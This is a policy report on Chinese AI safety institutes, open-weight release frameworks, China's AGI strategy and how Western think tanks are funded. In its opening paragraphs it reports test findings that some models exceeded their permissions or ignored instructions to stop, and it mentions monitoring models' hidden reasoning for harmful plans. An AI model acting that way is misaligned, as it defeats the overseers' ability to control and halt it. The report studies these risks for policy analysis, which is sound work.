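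The examples of harm similarly include voice fraud in the United States, a deepfake in an Irish election and falling youth employment in South Korea, but none from China. Beijing-AISI's own tests found that some models exceeded their permissions or ignored instructions to stop, but the report does not name the models. Foreign readers can learn a good deal from it about the risks that Chinese experts recognise, but much less about which Chinese systems have them.

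### Concordia and Z.AI on open models

The second document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), has a narrower scope. It sets out how a developer should decide whether to release an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall such a model or see how people use it, and others can train the safeguards out of it. Concordia wrote the framework with Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, a Chinese developer that grew out of research at Tsinghua.

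The authors deliberately leave out loss of control because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if that changes. Their argument is defensible, but the evidence may be missing only because few people have looked for it. The authors themselves stress that nobody can withdraw an open model, which could matter a great deal if the model turned out to be hard to control. Z.AI, which publishes open models, also benefits from the narrower scope.

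The authors give some attention to loss of control. They adopt the red lines in the Shanghai laboratory's framework, some of which cover this risk, and advise suspending a release that crosses one. They also want developers to disclose whether anyone monitors a model's hidden reasoning, which might contain a harmful plan even when the model's answers look harmless.

Their treatment of misuse is much more precise than Zeng's. They judge the danger from four things together:

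- the setting in which people will use the model
- who might abuse it
- what it can do once someone has modified it
- how well society can absorb the damage

A release becomes unacceptable when the first three outweigh the fourth. The paper gives no formula for this, so it is a matter of judgment. In practice, an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Developers should also test the most harmful version that a well-resourced attacker could make from it, because safeguards added after training are fragile. The paper cites research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

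Unlike Zeng's team, Tse and colleagues name a Chinese model, using DeepSeek-R1 to illustrate how better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get round a model's safeguards. They also cite the peer review of DeepSeek's research as an example of good practice, so the treatment is not hostile. Their example of a careful release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The release may well have been careful, but Z.AI is describing its own product in a document meant to guide the industry.

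According to both documents, open models need more caution than developers used to give them. Zeng's team recommends releasing models in phases, depending on their abilities and the risk of misuse. Fu's 2025 article announcing CnAISDA, by contrast, defended open models as safer because outsiders can find their faults.

### Criticism that Chinese institutions have published

Concordia has criticised Chinese companies more directly elsewhere, finding that only three of thirteen developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but Zhang and colleagues note that it did not disclose the evaluations.

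In 2026 Concordia AI also published results from its own monitoring of frontier models. According to headlines in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in May while safety against loss of control "stagnates", and risk scores had risen severalfold by August. Concordia is unlikely to have chosen these headlines if it wanted only to reassure foreigners.

This criticism is aimed at companies, however, and regulators might welcome pressure on companies to test more. Criticising the government's own rules is a harder case, and Zhang and colleagues did so in June 2026. Three of the six authors work at the public universities Tsinghua, Tongji and Fudan, and a fourth is also affiliated with Tsinghua. They argued that China's rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, that preparation for AI emergencies remains "underdeveloped", and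 that regulators should require tests for catastrophic risk.

The paper opens with Xi's call for early warning and emergency response and presents its proposal as a way to carry it out. Jargad's interviewee recommended this technique to would-be reformers. The paper appeared in English at a conference in Montreal, so it is better evidence of what Chinese scholars are allowed to tell foreigners than of what they are allowed to publish at home.

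### Do the experts believe their warnings?

People have offered three explanations for why state-backed centres warn of severe AI risk: the experts are sincere, the leadership has made the subject safe to discuss, and the warnings help China's diplomacy. The best test of the first explanation is whether the experts began giving these warnings before the leadership made the subject safe to discuss.

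| Date | Experts | Official documents and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2010s | Technical experts begin to discuss catastrophic risk | |
| 2021 | Xue chairs the body that publishes the ethical norms | The norms, issued under the science ministry, call for AI to stay under human control |
| May 2023 | Zeng and other Chinese experts sign the extinction statement | |
| October 2023 | Prominent Chinese scientists sign a joint statement in Oxford on uncontrolled AI development | China launches its Global AI Governance Initiative |
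| November 2023 | | China signs the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "catastrophic" harm |
| July 2024 | Yao warns that AI could eliminate humanity | The Central Committee calls for a system to supervise AI safety |
| September 2024 | Yao, Xue and others call for "emergency preparedness" | TC260's safety framework lists loss of human control |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA makes its debut | The national emergency plan lists AI next to earthquakes and epidemics |
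| April 2025 | | Xi calls for early warning and emergency response systems at a Politburo session on AI |

Chinese scientists raised catastrophic risk before official documents did. Zeng signed the extinction statement six months before China joined the Bletchley Declaration and more than a year before TC260's framework. There does not seem to have been an official line on extinction for him and his colleagues to repeat. Singer and colleagues also judged the experts' concern to be genuine after interviewing them.

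It is less clear whether experts or officials first raised loss of control. An official text called for human control of AI in 2021, well before the famous open letters, but Xue chaired the body that wrote it, so the expert and official roles overlapped. Emergency preparedness appeared in a national plan five months after it appeared in an experts' statement. This timing suggests the experts may have influenced the plan, though the government may already have been preparing it.

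Sincere belief also cannot explain why the state gives these experts in particular institutes and platforms. Officials can select experts whose views are useful to them. Foreigners may do the same, since they invite Chinese scientists who share their worries and hear much less from those who think the danger is exaggerated. Singer and colleagues regard the safety group as a minority in Chinese AI policy. Yao probably believes his own warning, but it is poor evidence of what most Chinese AI researchers think.

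### Has the leadership made the topic safe?

Top leaders have given work on AI risk more political backing since 2024. In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked international competition in AI could be a "gray rhino", a Chinese official term for an obvious danger that people ignore. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* notes that officials rarely apply the term to specific risks, and that its earlier uses in finance accompanied government action. The Politburo session that April produced a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". TC260's revised framework then made preventing loss of control a principle. By September 2026, Concordia had reported that the AI regulator itself had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

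Most of the new institutions and frameworks date from this period. An ambitious researcher could now reasonably expect a report on AI emergencies to interest a leader, which was much less certain in 2022.

Official approval can explain why more people joined in, but not why some spoke earlier. *Global Times* carried an article by Zeng on AI and international security as early as July 2023, according to the notes to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. The subject may never have been very dangerous to discuss, since a warning about machines does not challenge the Party.

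Approval of "AI safety" does not cover every kind of safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China's rules for generative AI require models to uphold "core socialist values". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese scientists and companies, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A scholar can discuss a model that escapes human control, but studying how the state's own use of AI might harm citizens would probably be much riskier.

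### Do the warnings serve China's diplomacy?

CnAISDA provides the best evidence for the diplomatic explanation. It was launched in Paris, and in June 2025 its website seemed to exist only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. The launch document also promotes the United Nations as the centre of AI governance, a long-standing Chinese preference. Fu used her article to defend the open models in which Chinese companies are strong.

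A former Biden administration official also told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that Beijing, unhappy about export controls and growing competition, at first gave proposals for AI talks "a cold shoulder". Later, the official said, it saw that the world expected China and the United States to show leadership and that there was "little downside" for China in talking. On this account, China's leaders agreed to talks for reasons of reputation, with little sign that fear of AI motivated them.

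The same testimony also weakens the explanation that the warnings were a diplomatic tool from the start. If they had been, Beijing would have had good reason to welcome the American proposals, but it seems to have held back around the time Chinese scientists were signing statements with Western colleagues. Diplomacy also fails to explain the domestic work, such as an emergency plan, a standards group with public security officials and red lines for Chinese companies' models, none of which China needs to make a good impression in Paris.

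Those domestic measures are still mostly plans and voluntary guidance, which involve little sacrifice. Zhang and colleagues point out that the government has not required developers to test for catastrophic risk. Its immediate priority remains economic growth. It would be stronger evidence of concern if a Chinese laboratory or regulator stopped a valuable model because of a frontier risk. The staged release of GLM-5.3 is a small step in that direction because Z.AI accepted a delay, though it eventually published the weights.

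The three explanations are compatible, since an expert can sincerely believe a warning that the foreign ministry also finds useful. Conviction best explains who spoke first and why their language was so strong. The leadership's approval explains the growth in institutions after 2024, and diplomacy explains CnAISDA's form and probably much of its state backing.

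## Security and foreign policy institutes and their assessments of competition

China's security and foreign policy institutes write mostly about who is ahead in AI, the purpose of American export controls, and how AI changes the military balance. Some describe their ties to the state on their websites, while researchers have had to piece together the ties of others from old press reports and staff biographies.

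### Which ties are documented

Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, is the most open about its government work. In a note at the end of a June 2026 essay collection, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, it says it takes on research projects from the foreign, science and finance ministries. It has also held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019. The note doesn't list the ministries' projects or what they paid, so readers can't tell whether a ministry commissioned a given essay.

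CIIS has the simplest tie to the state because the foreign ministry administers it directly. Li notes that it was not among the first 25 national high-end think tanks, but ranks it among China's top 20 official ones, largely because of its active exchanges with foreigners. Readers can only infer how closely its scholars follow the ministry in any particular article.

The military's institutes also have plain ties to the state. The National Defense University is part of the armed forces, and Li includes it in the same top 20. In 2022 he expected its president to become a full member of the Party's Central Committee, so the post is senior. A search found no text on AI from 2025 or 2026 by CIIS or a military institute. They have probably written some, perhaps only for officials.

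The main evidence for CICIR's tie to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) is a 2009 article in a Xinhua magazine. The public evidence does not show whether CICIR's researchers also do intelligence work, or whether the ministry approves their articles. Foreigners who meet them at conferences may not think of the ministry. In a summary of exchanges with India, Jargad lists CICIR with the DRC and CASS as institutes affiliated with the government, academies and universities. She thinks such meetings are useful even when the Chinese side presents a set narrative, because they reveal official priorities and can carry signals when relations are tense.

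### How a researcher traced one institute to the MSS

The Beijing Institute of Electronics Technology and Application (BIETA) is a technical institute that works on communications and information security. It is not a policy think tank, but it is a good example of how researchers can establish a hidden tie from open sources. Thorne (2025) used four kinds of evidence to do this in *BIETA*, a study for the American cybersecurity company Recorded Future.

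**Location.** BIETA's published address is next to or inside a compound in north-west Beijing that is almost certainly the ministry's headquarters.

Thorne found more than twenty current or former BIETA staff and judged that at least three were almost certainly or very likely Ministry of State Security personnel. One, Wu Shizhong, appears in several profiles as a BIETA researcher and headed the ministry's science and technology bureau in 2009. Another, He Dequan, joined BIETA as a senior engineer in 1983, the year the ministry was founded, and won a ministry science award in 1989.

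The University of International Relations in Beijing, which is subordinate to the ministry, advertises "very close cooperation" with BIETA. The university's cybersecurity school publicly names only three places where students can intern. One is BIETA, and another is a security testing centre that is almost certainly a public face of the ministry.

At least 40 of 87 academic papers by BIETA authors between 1991 and 2023 are about steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files. Spies can use steganography to communicate secretly, but civilian researchers also study it to learn how to detect it.

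Thorne concludes that BIETA is "almost certainly" affiliated with the ministry, "very likely" led by it, and "likely" a front for its First Research Institute. The last conclusion depends heavily on one name, You Xingang, which appears on a 2003 list of prizewinners as someone from the First Research Institute and is also the name of a later head of BIETA. The BIETA director would have been about 39 in 2003, young enough to qualify for the prize. The two institutes also seem to have worked on similar problems, such as shielding equipment against electromagnetic signals.

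Thorne acknowledges gaps in the evidence. Some sources name a different director for the years when You was supposedly in charge. A fourth employee shares a name with a ministry official on another list of award winners, but nothing else confirms they are the same person. Thorne found no direct link between the ministry and BIETA's subsidiary, and infers one only from BIETA's ownership of it. Many footnotes cite material that only Recorded Future holds. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, which gives it some incentive to find threats, but much of the main evidence is on archived public pages that anyone can check.

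State science programmes, including the National Natural Science Foundation, supported BIETA's steganography research as recently as 2019, so a civilian grant doesn't prove that the recipient is a civilian body.

Inferring affiliation from staff careers works less well for policy institutes, where people often move between government and scholarship. Fu Ying's career as a vice foreign minister shows that CISS has good access to the foreign ministry, but not that CISS is part of it. The evidence for CICIR's affiliation is stronger because an official magazine stated the relationship outright. Nobody has found such a statement for BIETA.

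### The AI race and export controls, for foreigners and for Chinese readers

CICIR's recent public writing on AI includes two short articles for foreign readers on China-US Focus, an English-language website run by a Hong Kong foundation. In December 2025 Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, argued that the Manhattan Project succeeded because of specific historical conditions, and that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough in the same way does not suit competition in AI. Li may have had in mind the Genesis Mission, an American programme to use AI in large scientific projects, which had begun the month before. In August 2025 Han Liqun wrote that technology and capital were now reshaping Washington as well as lobbying it. Both articles are about American choices, and foreign readers would learn little from them about how CICIR rates China's own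 AI.

Xiao Qian, a deputy director of CISS, goes further and objects to the idea of a race. In the CISS collection, Xiao argues that the United States has moved from governing innovation to "strategic competition", and that export controls, investment limits and technology alliances are now part of national security policy. Xiao warns that governments will mistake a technical failure for a hostile act, citing an international scientific report on AI safety, which stresses cyberattacks and biological risks, and experience of unofficial talks with Americans. Xiao asks Washington to change its thinking but makes no similar request of Beijing.

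The collection is in Chinese, and its introduction presents it as a contribution to the government dialogue on AI that the two presidents had just agreed to open. This suggests it was meant for officials and policy experts. But Xiao's essay and one by Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, had appeared in English on China-US Focus three days before the summit began, so the Chinese version is poor evidence of what CISS tells ministries in private.

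Xiao returned to the subject the next day in *Beyond the AI Race Reframing U.S.-China Relations in an Age of Uncertainty* (2026), which describes the language of a "race" as a defining feature of relations between the two countries. Chinese leaders use competitive language too. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. When Chinese experts tell foreigners that AI should not be a race, they are criticising American policy, which doesn't mean that Beijing is willing to come second.

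Articles in Chinese academic journals use much harsher language. In *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略*, Cai and Wang (2025), of Fudan University in Shanghai, describe American technology policy as increasingly "war-like". They sort its measures into attrition, denial, punishment and risk, four traditional strategies of war. Their evidence is a survey of American policies, including export controls, investment screening, limits on scientific exchange and tax relief for favoured industries. They argue that the technology gap is closing fast and that the United States is panicking about losing its dominance. The National Social Science Fund supported the work.

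Chinese scholars disagree about how long American pressure will last. Zhu and Ling (2025), in *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0*, see technology as the centre of American policy towards China but doubt that Washington can sustain that policy for long. They argue that Americans are divided over China, that allies have their own interests, and that the United States no longer has a large enough lead in overall power. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹*, expect a long strategic stalemate that could lead to either stability or confrontation. Zhu and Ling work at Nanjing University and Wang and Jiang at CASS, both state institutions, so state ownership has not led scholars to the same forecast. The difference matters for AI policy because a country that expects a stalemate has more reason to replace foreign chips regardless of expense than one that can wait for technology controls to weaken.

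The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. An English-language analysis from Fudan University argues that the yard kept growing as Washington added chips, chipmaking equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory, until the controls targeted the whole process by which China develops frontier AI. It argues that US policy shifted again under Trump's second administration, from denying China technology to contesting control of the global AI ecosystem. This is a reasonable account of how the controls grew, and many American critics of the policy would accept it.

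These authors all take positions compatible with Beijing's opposition to the controls. Their claim that the gap is closing also supports the official message that containment will fail. That claim is harder to reconcile with CAICT's finding that leading Chinese models were clearly behind in reasoning, though a large gap can still be shrinking.

### Military AI

The most detailed text on military AI in the CISS collection is by Qi Haotian, a civilian scholar at Peking University. Qi notes that China has repeatedly promised not to enter an AI arms race, but that neither country is willing to show weakness in this field. Each treats the other's new systems as pressure to do more. Qi warns that the two could win the race but lose their security.

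Qi even rejects the usual description of this as a "security dilemma", in which two states that only want to be safe frighten each other into arming. Qi argues that both countries are trying to use new technology to change the situation in their own favour. This is a frank argument to publish in China, because it treats Chinese and American motives as alike.

The risks grow with the level of command. In a single weapon or unit, AI speeds up intelligence and targeting, and the effects of a failure are fairly limited. Across a theatre of war, automated decisions on both sides could happen too fast for commanders to control and turn an accident into a battle. At the strategic level, better detection could let the stronger side find the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then fear it must use its weapons or lose them. Qi suggests a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which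 is close to China's long-standing policy.

Qi also proposes a crisis channel with a deliberately narrow job. It would not settle who was to blame. The two sides would only check whether an AI-related anomaly was real, local, disguised or still spreading, and would exchange a short standard message with:

- the time of the incident and the sectors affected
- how confident each side is about the cause
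- any signs of disguise
- what each side has done to contain the problem

Qi argues from reasoning and published policy, gives no data on Chinese weapons, and does not say which military is ahead. The comparison of the two countries' rules is also uneven. For the United States, Qi cites a Pentagon directive that requires human judgment over the use of force and senior review of some autonomous weapons. The Chinese texts Qi cites are diplomatic papers about what all countries should do. Qi describes China's approach as somewhat more explicit about regulation but names no internal Chinese rule to compare with the directive.

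Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun wants other nuclear powers to join them, but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and thinks AI might bring some benefits there. Sun therefore suggests that China and the United States study each step of a nuclear decision and agree on more specific red lines.

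### Is Beijing pursuing artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can learn and reason across most fields about as well as a person. American companies and officials often describe a race with China to build it first. Observers disagree about whether China's leaders are also trying to build AGI first, and the answer affects how much Washington thinks it would lose by slowing down.

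The strongest version of the claim that AGI is a top priority for Beijing comes from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that the Party sees frontier research and wide adoption as two parts of one strategy. In this account, adoption brings growth and political support, while breakthroughs free China from foreign technology. Johnson cites policy documents and local programmes as evidence.

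| Evidence | Johnson's conclusion | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 national AI plan mentions models and theory for "general artificial intelligence" | AGI was a goal from the start | It is one research topic in a long plan |
| In 2020 Beijing's city government and two ministries backed an institute to build agents with core human abilities | The state created a home for AGI research | One institute does not show a national priority |
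| In 2023 Beijing's city government promised computing power, training data and research on "new paths toward AGI" | Local governments tested the policy first | The measures also cover ordinary uses in medicine, finance and driving |
| In June 2025 the industry ministry discussed "general large models" for manufacturing | AGI became part of industrial strategy | A general model can be today's technology |
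| In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan, with goals up to 2035 | Applied AGI became a national benchmark | The passages Johnson quotes speak of agents and foundation models, not AGI |

Part of the problem is that the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI in the American sense or "general-purpose AI", which describes any large model with many uses. Johnson quotes the term from the 2017 plan but later writes that central policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use it.

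In the CISS collection, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly put forward AGI. Lu describes the United States as following a "model-centred" road, on which a few companies push for ever more capable models, while China follows an "infrastructure" road and spreads computing power, data and applications through the economy. According to Lu, the American approach could become locked into one technique, while the Chinese one is hard to coordinate and may produce breakthroughs more slowly.

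Lu's evidence is also a list of policies, and some of it is overstated. Lu dates systematic American planning for AGI to a 2016 White House report, but that report put AGI at least decades away. The claim about Chinese documents is also too strong, given the wording of the 2017 plan. Neither Lu nor Johnson mentions that the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023. An English version of Lu's essay, published on China-US Focus, offers foreign readers the reassuring message that China is on a different path, so diplomacy may have influenced the emphasis.

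Western writers without that diplomatic interest have reached similar conclusions. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of an escalating race "powerful, yet misleading" and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, also sees the two countries pursuing different goals. The Carnegie Endowment found in June 2025 that Beijing had put more weight on economic growth and domestic adoption since the release of DeepSeek-R1, while still seeking self-sufficiency.

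The best argument against Johnson is that, in its central plans, the state mostly tells ministries and companies to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. This continued after Johnson wrote. Lu cites a January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing, and the industry ministry gave companies the same message a month later. Investment in Chinese AI companies was also about a tenth of the American level in early 2025, according to CAICT's figures, which would be surprising if the leadership believed it was in a decisive race.

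Johnson could reply that the leadership does not have to choose, since money earned from applications can pay for frontier research. That argument works less well for advanced chips, because export controls have made them scarce and a chip running a factory's chatbot cannot train a new model at the same time. A central decision to reserve a large share of China's best chips for frontier training would be good evidence for Johnson. Such a decision might well be secret, so its absence from public documents counts only a little against the claim.

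The documents show that the Chinese state funds some AGI research and wants to lead in AI, but most of the central texts suggest that it ranks adoption above AGI. Chinese companies may be more ambitious than the state. Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. China could therefore come close to AGI through its companies even if the leadership never makes it the top priority.

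### The Peking University report that disappeared

On 30 January 2022, Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies published a report on technological competition with the United States. It was one of the frankest Chinese assessments of the technology gap, and it was online for only a few days. Wang Jisi, the institute's president and one of China's best-known America specialists, led the work. His team compared the two countries in information technology, AI and aerospace, and considered what would happen if their technology sectors separated, or "decoupled". They concluded that both countries would lose, but that "it appears that it would cost China more" (quoted in Lo, *Tech war*).

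The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China's tech deficiencies get deleted?* summarises the paper's view that the United States led in AI computing power and algorithms, while China had more data and was ahead in facial recognition, speech recognition and computer vision. The paper also described Chinese ministries and companies as having trouble influencing international standards.

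According to Asia Times, the report found that 34 percent of China's top AI students stayed in China and 56 percent went to the United States. Of the Chinese students who studied AI in the United States, 88 percent stayed there and 10 percent returned. The report recommended more research spending, more international exchange and greater efforts to keep talent.

The paper was removed from the institute's website on Thursday 3 February, according to Asia Times. South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* reported that on Friday 4 February the paper was marked as deleted by its author in a notice on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing platform. The China Project wrote that the paper was offline in less than a day, but this is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. According to Asia Times, the removal followed coverage of the paper on Tuesday and Wednesday by media in Hong Kong,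 Taiwan and the United States.

Nobody outside knows who decided to remove the paper, or why. The institute gave no reason. WeChat's notice shows only that the deletion came from the author's account, and someone may have told the institute to do it. Commentators cited by Asia Times thought Beijing did not want a publication that predicted defeat in a technology war, and The China Project also presumed that officials found the paper too negative. But the paper may have become a problem only when foreign media picked it up, just before the Beijing Winter Olympics, which would fit the timing equally well. There is no sign that the government commissioned the paper, so the rule against publishing commissioned work without permission may not have applied.

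Most of the assessment later reappeared in *The Coming Technology Picture* (Wang, 2023), an English article that covers the same three fields and that Peking University still hosted on another institute's website. Wang Jisi wrote that China follows in most areas, keeps pace in a few and leads in "an extremely small number". In AI, he found only limited gaps in software and models but a clear American lead in original research, computing power, military applications and senior talent. He also blamed poor coordination between Chinese government agencies for the mixed messages China sends in international AI talks.

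The article does not mention the deleted report, the percentages on students, or the conclusion that China would lose more from decoupling. It also appeared in English, on a site for foreigners. Chinese scholars could evidently still write that China was behind. The report may have been deleted because it compared losses directly, in Chinese, during a trade dispute.

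## How Western think tanks are funded and what difference it makes

Western institutes that write about China's AI also depend on governments, companies and a few large donors, so dividing Western and Chinese institutes into independent and dependent is too simple. Independence can mean having many funders, choosing one's own leaders, being free to publish, or having rivals who are free to publish opposing views, and an institute can have one of these without the others.

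Comparisons are fairest between institutes that do similar work. RAND, a large American non-profit that does research mostly for the federal government, resembles CAICT in advising officials on technical policy. Georgetown University's CSET is comparable to Tsinghua's two centres, I-AIIG and CISS. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which the Australian government owns, is closest to CIIS, which China's foreign ministry administers.

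### Number of funders

RAND's *How We're Funded* reports income of $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year, not counting subcontracts and research RAND started itself. ASPI's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2025) reports income of A$12.2 million in 2023–24.

| Source of income | RAND, 2025 | ASPI, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Own country's defence department and armed forces | 39% | 33% |
| Other national government bodies | 32% | 29% |
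| Foreign governments | 3% | 14% |
| Foundations, donors, non-profits and universities | 22% | 3% |
| Arms companies | Not listed separately | 4% |
| Everything else | 4% | 17% |

RAND's first figure includes funding from some other national security agencies. Adding funding from the Department of Homeland Security would raise it to 52 percent. ASPI's first figure covers only its core grant from the Department of Defence.

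RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, but about 71 percent of its income comes from the US federal government. Most of that money comes through contracts and would probably count as operating income in a Chinese budget. RAND could then look as much like a business as the China Academy of Industrial Internet does.

Private donors are becoming more important to RAND. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report contributions of $96.7 million in 2025, up from $32.7 million the year before. These totals count firm pledges when donors make them, not when they pay. At the end of the year, one donor owed roughly $35 million, about 68 percent of all unpaid pledges.

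CSET's early funding was even less varied. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, "incubated" the centre with a grant in January 2019 and became its main funder. CSET announced that a later increase of $42 million brought total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025.

CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 13 donors by size of gift. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, gave at least $1 million, as did an individual, Craig Falls. The list covers only gifts made in 2025. Open Philanthropy is not on it, but its earlier grants may still have been paying for some of the work. Nvidia, which sells the chips that American export controls restrict, gave less than $15,000. That is too little to make CSET dependent on Nvidia, but Google's gift is large enough to matter to a university centre.

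ASPI's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) lists A$397,671 from arms companies, including A$150,000 from Thales Australia for a conference. Foreign governments gave A$1.44 million, more than half of it from the US State Department. ASPI therefore has more reason to worry about its reputation with governments than with arms companies, although critics often associate Western security institutes with the latter.

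The arms industry is a more important funder of some other think tanks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the arms maker Northrop Grumman among its donors of $500,000 or more in 2022–23, along with Open Philanthropy and a US Air Force office.

Chinese institutes such as CISS and CAICT can also have several funders, so the two systems differ less in the number of funders than in how much the institutes disclose about them. ASPI publishes the funder, purpose and amount of individual grants, RAND names funders of $100,000 or more, and CSET gives amounts as ranges. CISS names the ministries it works for but not the projects or the amounts.

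### Who chooses the leaders

RAND's own board of trustees chooses its president. At CSET, which is part of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, Helen Toner became interim executive director in September 2025 and has since taken the job permanently. The school's dean praised her interim appointment in CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), but the announcement does not make clear who made the final decision.

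People move between government, donors and institutes in the West too. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, came from the research agency of the US intelligence services and later became RAND's president. Such careers can give an institute good access to officials and an outlook it shares with its funders, as they do in China.

ASPI is the hardest Western think tank to contrast sharply with Chinese ones. It is a company wholly owned by the Australian government, and the defence minister appoints its governing council. In 2024–25 it also hosted seconded staff from Australia's defence department and electronic spy agency, and from government bodies in the United States, Japan, South Korea and France.

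However, the council must include a nominee of the opposition leader, and the minister can lose office at an election. CIIS has no comparable check, because the Party supervises the foreign ministry, CIIS itself and any institute its staff might move to. Tsinghua's deputy Party secretary heads the management committee at CISS. A Georgetown dean might also interfere in a centre's work, but has no say over who runs RAND.

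### Who can stop publication

Government customers have a good deal of control over what RAND studies. RAND describes its topics as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". It runs four federally funded research and development centres for government sponsors. The Army, the Air Force, the Office of the Secretary of War and the Department of Homeland Security each sponsor one.

Some of this work is classified and goes only to decision-makers. That probably includes the most detailed American assessments of Chinese military AI, so readers in Beijing cannot see them, much as foreigners cannot see China's internal briefs. RAND publishes most of its research free of charge, but it does not specify in its public descriptions of the centres whether a client can stop an unclassified report from being published.

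CSET's long grants give it more choice over what it studies. In the announcement of the enlarged grant, Dewey Murdick, then its director, said researchers could pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. Murdick was thanking the main funder at the time, but the point is plausible, because a centre with several years of general funding does not need to find someone to pay for each report.

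ASPI agrees some of its research projects with the Department of Defence. Its charter also requires it to give the government alternative advice. In 2024–25 it published 34 reports and 995 website articles, some about matters on which the government had already taken a position, such as the defence budget.

In these Western cases, restrictions mostly come from a particular contract or from access to secret information, and a researcher bound by neither can publish. In China, the Party's line applies to all of a think tank's work, whether or not anyone commissioned it, so a Tsinghua scholar who pays for a study personally is still subject to the university's Party committee.

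### When an institute displeases a funder

In 2025, ASPI's annual defence budget study concluded that spending did not match the threats Australia faced. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dismissed the study. ASPI's head, Justin Bassi, replied publicly that the institute "was set up to deliver the hard truths to the government of the day" (The Nightly, *Australian Strategic Policy Institute head Justin Bassi responds to Anthony Albanese's dismissal*). That October, ASPI still described the Department of Defence as a crucial source of funding.

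The government had already decided to change how it funds the institute, though. In February 2024 the head of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) asked Peter Varghese, a former senior diplomat, to review state funding of security research outside government. He reported in July in *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work* (Varghese, 2024). APO's summary of the review, under the same title, puts the funding he reviewed at about A$40 million a year.

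The government agreed to stop paying for ASPI's Washington office when the contracts ended in mid-2025. Varghese also recommended replacing direct operating grants with competitive ones from 2027, adding a defence department observer to ASPI's council and giving the council more say over its own membership. The government accepted eight of the review's 14 recommendations in full and three in principle.

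The review began more than a year before the argument over the 2025 budget study, so it was not a punishment for that study, though ministers may have had older complaints. ASPI says politely that the changes brought "some funding challenges" but confirmed the value of independent think tanks. It has good reason to be polite, because it will soon have to apply to the same government for money.

The new *Defence Strategic Policy Research Program* offers A$58.3 million in operating funding over five years from 2027–28, or about A$11.7 million a year for all the institutes that win grants. ASPI alone received A$4 million in core funding in 2023–24. Ministers now agree on a list of research priorities every year, according to PM&C's *2026-27 priorities for government funding of strategic policy research*. The list gives them more influence over topics and looks rather like those that Chinese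 funds publish.

PM&C's *Principles-based framework for strategic policy work* also tells the Australian government to fund critical reviews of its own policies, and to engage several institutes on the same topic when a policy is important. China's 2015 guidelines similarly ask departments to compare think tanks' assessments. The first Australian grants have yet to start, so nobody knows whether critics of the government will be less likely to win them.

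American governments can treat think tanks much more harshly. In spring 2025 the Trump administration put on leave nearly all the staff of the Wilson Center, a foreign policy institute created by Congress. It also dismissed most of the staff of the US Institute of Peace, whose ousted leaders went to court. Both institutes depended on federal money and a legal status from Congress, which made them easier targets than private institutes.

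Newhouse (2026) reports in *State Department's push to cancel hundreds of contracts left behind a trail* that the State Department cancelled hundreds of contracts and that a watchdog later found many mistakes in how it did so. The cancellations were not aimed specifically at think tanks, but they show how quickly a change of government can affect anyone who relies on official contracts. RAND seems to have avoided the worst effects. Its income from contracts and grants was almost the same in 2025 as in 2024, and in April 2026 it expected no significant terminations.

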